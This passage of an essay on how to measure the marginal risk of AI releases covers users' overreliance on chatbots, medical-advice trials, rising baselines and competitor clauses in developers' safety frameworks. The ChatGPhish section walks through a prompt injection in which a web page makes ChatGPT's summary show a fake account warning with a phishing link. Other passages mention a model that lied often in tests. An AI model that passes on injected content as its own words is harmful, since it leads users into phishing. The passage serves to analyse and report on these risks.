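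These numbers also provide the best argument for trusting an assistant. Access to the chatbot raises average accuracy if the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time, because a correct answer adds 25 points and a wrong one subtracts only 15. When it was right, it evidently corrected many people who would otherwise have been wrong. But the threshold depends on the baseline. If 60% of people had answered correctly with a search engine, the chatbot would have to be right more than about 73% of the time to do better.

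An assistant that is usually wrong can also lead people to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. Without AI, 27% of answers were right and 44% of people admitted they didn't know. With AI, these figures fell to 9% and 3%. If all the remaining answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers tripled, from 29% to 88%. Paying people for accuracy raised the share of right answers only to 16%. Few people would choose such a poor model, so the result shows how heavily people can rely on bad advice rather than how much harm ordinary use does.

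### Judging and checking answers

People follow wrong answers partly because they can't see how unsure the model was. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these partly indicate how likely it is to be right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the user's confidence in it the calibration gap. In the paper's illustration, a model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, while a person reading the explanation puts the chance at 95%.

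In experiments with 301 people, users generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, users overestimated accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users' poor calibration therefore comes partly from how assistants word their explanations, which developers can fix without making the answers more accurate.

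Users can also correct for a misleading tone by checking the source, but few do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References (2026)* found that people clicked on or hovered over source links less than 25% of the time on every chatbot it tested. ChatGPT's users did so most often, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Users remained highly satisfied even with a system whose references were less accurate.

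A low rate of checking among AI users shows added risk only if people check more when they search the web. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 96 students who used AI alone, web search alone or both. The AI-only group finished fastest and trusted its tool most, but paid less attention to evidence and tried less often to confirm answers elsewhere. Students with both tools had the highest checking rate (78%) and did best on a similar follow-up task. All the students were told to verify their answers, so the study doesn't show that people with both tools would check without being told. The AI-only students also had fewer ways to check.

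Some people combine chatbots and web search unprompted. In *Sword and Shield (2025)*, a study of how people use AI around disinformation, several participants preferred the web for checking facts. Two used a chatbot for an overview and then searched for reliable sources, so the assistant added a step to their search instead of replacing it.

Search users aren't always careful either. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) note in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* that people looking for health information often take an answer from the results page or a single site. People can also be falsely confident after reading web pages. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, and those who read retrieved passages were more confident in their wrong judgements than those who read an AI's explanation.

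### A deceptive link inside an assistant's answer

Content can become more dangerous because of where it appears. *Permiso's ChatGPhish*, published by a security company on 29 May 2026, demonstrated that a web page could place deceptive links inside ChatGPT's answer. A user who asked for a summary of the page got a genuine one, followed by what looked like a security notice about the user's account, with a working link to a site the attacker chose. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page. The page could also make ChatGPT display a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone and so bypasses the desktop browser's warnings.

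This prompt injection required the assistant only to repeat the attacker's message where the user expected to hear from ChatGPT, not to take any harmful action itself. Permiso argued that the answer gives outside content the assistant's credibility. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) noted that the attack did not compromise ChatGPT itself.

According to Permiso, it reported the problem on 29 April through the programme OpenAI uses for such reports. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which the programme first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline lists no fix before publication.

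Permiso showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how many people would fall for it. To measure the added risk, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same link on the original page or in the assistant's summary, then compare how often each group clicks. The low click rates on source links suggest that many users would ignore the link in the summary, though a warning about their account is a stronger reason to click than a footnote.

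By October, criminals were exploiting trust in ChatGPT's website in another way. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reported that attackers had built a custom chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the real site. It sent visitors to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a command that could install malware. The campaign also used Google Sites, so a fair baseline would be a similar scam hosted on another trusted company's site. Comparing the attack with a scam on an unknown website would overstate how much AI contributed to it.

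### Trials of medical advice

In medicine, people may gain little from an accurate assistant because they don't know what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to assess. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge.

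Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and only about 43% of all choices were right.

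Excessive trust doesn't explain this result. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Users also had trouble picking the right suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final lists. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

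The models in this trial are now old, and later ones may ask better questions. But a high score on a medical exam won't show whether they do, because Bean and colleagues found that such scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models.

Tests without patients measure only the chance of a bad answer. *CARE-Bench (2026)* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suited to home care. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure (2026)*, attributes part of such failure rates to the way researchers set up the test. Neither the original figures nor corrected ones would measure how many patients follow the advice, or what they would have done after a web search instead.

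*Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* reports that 285 of 2,460 people surveyed (11.6%) had put off or cancelled health care because of AI advice. This is evidence that people act on what assistants tell them. But some of the 285 would have stayed at home after reading a website instead, and some did not need a doctor, so the share who suffered added harm because of AI could be much smaller than 11.6%.

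### Which users and which questions

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted technology more were more prone to cognitive surrender. *The Decision to Verify (2026)* likewise found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, trust made people less likely to reach the right one, while scepticism and digital literacy helped. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

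The people who rely most on wrong answers in these findings aren't necessarily the ones who would have been safer with a search engine, since someone with poor digital literacy may also be bad at judging websites. The added risk is probably greatest for people who used to search competently and have stopped checking because the assistant is usually right.

Long-term users might fit that description. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who often used AI trusted AI-labelled text more than others did. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust AI may also use it more. None of these experiments followed users for months or tested people who treat a chatbot as a companion, so they can't show whether people rely on a chatbot more as the relationship develops.

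The type of question matters as well as the user. Simmich and colleagues gave 97 Australians health-service questions to answer with either Microsoft Copilot or Google. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google, but the results varied by task.

| Task | Copilot | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the service that handles aged-care applications | 84% | 58% |
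| Listing eligibility criteria for an allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Giving a correct helpline number | 64% | 79% |
| Finding a nearby mental health centre (fully correct) | 53% | 69% |

Copilot clearly leads in the first two rows, but Google's lead in the last two could be chance. The pattern is still plausible, because an assistant is good at gathering scattered rules, while a search engine can take someone straight to the official page with the right phone number. The scoring also favoured Copilot, because its users wrote much longer answers and the researchers gave points for correct information without deducting any for mistakes.

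People also seem to miss errors more often when little appears to be at stake. *But it sounded confident* found that users often recognised inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, but could miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Disclaimers made people only slightly more willing to seek a second opinion. An assistant's mistake about a symptom that looks minor but isn't may therefore do more harm than an equally serious mistake about chest pain, because many people with chest pain would see a doctor whatever the assistant told them.

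## Baselines that rise with each release

When a developer uses a post-AI baseline to decide whether to release a model, it compares the model with the riskiest ones already available. Each risky release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the baseline can rise. In a trial of phishing emails or medical advice, the baseline stays fixed during the trial.

Suppose a rule lets a developer release any model that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 10% over the current baseline, which includes the effects of earlier releases. If ten models are released in turn, by one company or several, and each raises the risk by 9%, all ten comply with the rule. Together they multiply the original risk by 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.37.

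| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 9% | 9% |
| 2nd | 9% | 19% |
| 5th | 9% | 54% |
| 10th | 9% | 137% |

The second release would already have broken the limit if risk were measured from the starting point. The rule restricts the size of each increase but not the number of increases. If six developers each released four such models a year, the risk would be almost eight times as high after twelve months. Developers can also split a large increase into smaller ones. A model that adds 30% fails the test, but three successive versions that add about 9.1% each would pass and raise the risk by the same total.

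These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much risk real releases add. A model that gives criminals nothing they didn't already have adds no risk, and neither do ten such models. But risk can still rise a lot over a series of releases that each pass the test.

Chen and Alaga warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives much the same warning. It calls the problem risk creep, and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everybody. If that developer's model raises the risk by half, the next developer measures its own 9% increase from the higher level.

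### Clauses about competitors' safeguards

A post-AI comparison can also affect how well a developer guards a model it already considers dangerous. Three large developers provide for this in their safety frameworks.

| Framework | When safeguards may be weaker | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Stay more cautious than that developer, acknowledge the overall risk, press the US government to act |
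| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a model with a high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and share information to show it |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards | None specific to competitors; this is one factor in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

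According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version no longer required an emergency. In May 2025 the policy still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels, and the exception allowing weaker safeguards was in a footnote.

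In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by two of the same researchers, Williams and Freund, describes the change as a reversal of the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lagged. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has kept the protections it already had.

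The version in force since July 2026 states this explicitly for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safeguards. Neither promise applies when the race is close and some competitors are careless, the situation that most worries the company. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

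Anthropic has added a check on its own use of marginal risk arguments. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it.

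OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. Its rules for accepting a risk do not mention competitors. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach, so the clause survived, although by August the company was reportedly rewriting that framework. Because California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law, the newer framework's stricter wording may limit how OpenAI can use the clause.

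Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability for misuse, the company compares it with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, it may consider other public models, because a release adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. A model can therefore count as dangerous against the first baseline but acceptable against the second. For misalignment, where the danger is that the model itself acts against human intentions, the framework does not list competitors' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards. It does compare the company's security with other developers' security for both kinds of danger.

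According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company take open models into account when deciding how securely to protect its own weights. A thief gains little by stealing weights if equally capable ones are free to download. They found it less clear whether the Code allows the same reasoning for safety measures, such as blocking dangerous requests.

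There is little sign that any developer has formally used one of these competitor clauses. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones pull ahead, had not yet arisen. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reviews several cases in which developers evaded, ignored or rewrote their commitments, but none of them involved the formal use of such a clause. Elon Musk's xAI had set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie in a standard test, then released one that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. OpenAI defended the safeguards on one of its coding models by calling its framework's wording ambiguous. A developer under pressure may find it easier to reinterpret a rule than to invoke an exception that requires a public announcement.

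### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ask what a company would need to know before it could relax its safeguards without raising the total risk. First, it would need to know that a competitor's model has passed the danger threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.

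The company must then know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. It can see how the competitor's model behaves but not all of the safeguards protecting it, some of which the competitor may keep secret. Different techniques can also protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

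Finally, it must know that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. That requires a definition of "meaningfully", which the frameworks do not give. If a company was right 80% of the time on each of these three points, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right on all three only about half the time. Commercial pressure also gives it a reason to overestimate the competitor's capabilities and underestimate the competitor's safeguards.

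For deliberate misuse, a competitor's model is a substitute only for criminals who know it can help them and can easily switch to it. Suppose a competitor's weakly guarded model could help 100 criminals who want to carry out an attack, but 30 of them don't know this and another 20 can't get it to run. The other 50 can already use it. If a famous company with an equally capable model then lowers its safeguards to the same level, up to 50 more criminals get help.

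Criminals must also gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. A criminal could use one for steps the other does badly, so even someone who already has the competitor's model may benefit from a second unguarded one.

Accidents don't depend on criminals' choices, and a competitor's weak safeguards don't protect another company's users from them. Suppose weak safeguards lead to serious harm in one conversation in a million, and strong ones in one in ten million. A competitor with weak safeguards and 100 million conversations a month causes 100 cases of harm, while a company with strong safeguards and 400 million conversations causes 40. If the company adopts the competitor's standard, its own total rises to 400 and the combined total rises from 140 to 500.

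Williams and colleagues expect the combined risk from several models that escape human control to exceed the sum of their individual risks, because the models could exchange code or strategies. They also warn that if a company recognises a risk, guards against it and later weakens the safeguards because a competitor has none, it will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

A promise to stay more protective than the competitor is a weak limit by itself. If three developers each block 99% of dangerous requests and a fourth blocks 50%, the three could relax to 60% and still be more protective than the fourth, but each would let through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should rule this out, but it might not stop the three from getting there in small steps that each look insignificant.

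### Why the third developer seems to add so little

Some critics object to the comparison on moral grounds, as in the earlier example of the two virus laboratories. In ordinary life, other people's recklessness rarely excuses one's own, especially when lives are at stake. Critics also consider the argument uncooperative, because developers could agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. If each developer instead treats the others' behaviour as fixed, they all have an excuse to keep building such systems.

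They also note that there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so if each accounts for an equal share of the total risk, that share is between a tenth and a third. If the total risk were a 10% chance of human extinction, each of ten developers would still account for 1%, which hardly anyone would call acceptable.

A reply is that the last developer may add far less than an equal share. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of aligning it, meaning that the system does what people intend. The first such system decides the outcome, because an aligned one would stop dangerous ones from following. With n developers whose chances of success are independent, the risk of catastrophe is

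0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer raises the risk from 86.4% to 89.28%. This increase of 2.88 percentage points is about a thirtieth of the total risk, rather than a third. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add only 2.88 points, because the risk would be 86.4% with just the other two. The three claims add up to 8.64 points, so they leave out more than 80 points of the risk. The harm is overdetermined, as in Parfit's example of two gunmen, either of whom would have killed the victim alone.

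The reply's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't make the third developer's decision look any better. The risk falls by 2.88 points if one developer stops, by 17.28 if two stop, and by the full 89.28 if all three stop. The marginal figure measures only what one company can achieve alone, and it is smallest where a joint decision would achieve the most.

Equal shares work better for small, independent risks like those of the two virus laboratories, where the second added almost as much as the first. Correlation between risks reduces the marginal figure again. If all the developers use the same method, and it is either safe for everyone or dangerous for everyone, the third developer may add nothing to a risk that is already large.

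The calculation leaves out competition, which works in the other direction. Suppose the third developer's arrival makes all of them hurry, so that each has only a 5% chance of aligning its system instead of 10%. The total risk becomes 94.24%, and the third developer has added 7.84 percentage points, nearly three times the original estimate.

The difficulty of agreeing to stop depends on what the developers believe. A company that accepted these numbers would have little reason to go first, since its own staff would face a 72% chance of dying. Each company might be glad to stop if it were sure the others would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and the main obstacle is a lack of trust. If each company instead expects to gain by continuing whatever the others do, they face a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance won't be enough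 and an agreement would need penalties.

### The case for letting the baseline move

A baseline fixed at a past date doesn't account for later changes in the world, which can include better defences as well as worse threats. If hospitals have stockpiled a treatment for a disease since that date, help with spreading the disease does less damage than a comparison with the past would suggest. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer may be unable to keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules, and may fall behind others that use weaker safeguards.

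Developers argue that a safeguard adopted by only one company can burden it heavily and prevent little harm. In the earlier invented example, withholding the new model lowered beginners' success rate only from 30% to 28%. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards lose much of their social value if the rest of the industry does not adopt them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

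This argument benefits the companies that make it, which doesn't make it wrong. But it assumes that competitors would carry on as before. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and could have led others to act. A calculation that holds everyone else's behaviour fixed leaves out that effect. Williams and colleagues also note that caution has some commercial advantages, such as customers' trust and readiness for future regulation.

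Another argument is that a strict limit discourages honesty, because it gives a company a reason not to find out that it has reached the limit. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could have forced a slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

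Williams and Freund point out that an exception for small marginal increases creates a similar temptation, because the company can go ahead if it calls the increase small. They prefer that Anthropic admit it may not pause and explain its reasoning in public. They came to that view after a negative first reaction, and they still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

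### Trains and hip implants

The European rail principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one also uses a moving baseline, but it allows no increase in risk. If ten generations of trains are each 9% safer than the last, the risk falls by 61%. A post-AI baseline can rise because it is set by the riskiest models available and the rules usually allow a small increase.

Even the rail principle doesn't cap the total number of accidents. If each journey stays as safe as before but the number of journeys doubles, the expected number of accidents doubles too. The same would happen with an AI assistant that was as safe as its predecessor but had twice as many users.

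Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. They do know of similar reasoning in biosecurity, where specialists may consider the added risk from one more laboratory working with a virus to be fairly low if several already do. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, work under strict outside supervision.

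American regulation of medical devices shows how a chain of comparisons can drift. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get clearance by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device may have got clearance the same way, so a chain can reach back to devices that were sold before Congress created the system in 1976 and that the FDA never systematically assessed.

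Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, back through a chain of 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. DePuy did not have to test the implant in patients before selling it. The company recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

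Researchers studied this implant because it had failed, so this one case doesn't show how often such chains go wrong. But the Institute of Medicine found in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that the process was generally not designed to establish whether a device was safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. The law also lets a manufacturer compare a new device with an older one whose maker has voluntarily withdrawn it, so a bad product can remain a baseline after doctors have stopped using it.

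Nobody put a number on the risk that each new version of the implant added, unlike in the sum of ten 9% increases. Regulators accepted each device as similar enough to the last. A developer has to make the same sort of judgement when it compares its safeguards with a competitor's "equivalent" or "comparable" ones.

### Fixed dates, shared budgets and double reporting

The simplest remedy is to measure every release against a baseline from one fixed date. With a 10% limit on the total increase, the second release in the example would fail. But the first developer's 9% would leave only about 0.9% for everyone else, which rewards whoever releases first. A regulator would also have to decide when changes in the world justified a new reference date, and each new date would let the baseline rise again.

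A shared risk budget deals with the first problem by dividing the allowed increase in risk among releases in advance. If ten releases together may raise the risk by no more than 10%, each can add just under 1%. This would stop risk creep among the developers that took part, but a developer outside the scheme could use up the whole budget. The scheme also needs an authority to divide the budget and a common way of measuring each model's share, and neither exists. If a model runs only on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it and return its share to the budget, but this isn't possible once the weights are published.

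The Frontier Model Forum suggests a looser commitment, in which developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to do the same. This would discourage any one company from falling behind on safety, but it would not stop total risk from growing as models became more capable. The commitment would also require less of developers if the industry's standards weakened.

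It would be much easier for developers to report both baselines. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. A developer that went further and reported both would have to say that the tenth model added 9% to the risk from models already available, and that the risk was now 137% higher than at the reference date. To measure both increases, a trial with volunteers would need three groups: one with the tools of the reference date, one with everything available today except the new model, and one with the new model as well.

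Reporting two numbers doesn't stop a release, however, and the company may have produced both. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on the company's own account, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where companies must follow standards that an outside board writes under a federal regulator's supervision. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. An outside body could also choose the reference date, so that a developer couldn't pick the year that made its model look best.

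Chen and Alaga also want developers to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That requires deciding in advance how much total risk is too much and who must act when the industry reaches that level, because by then every developer may be able to show that its own latest model added only 9%.
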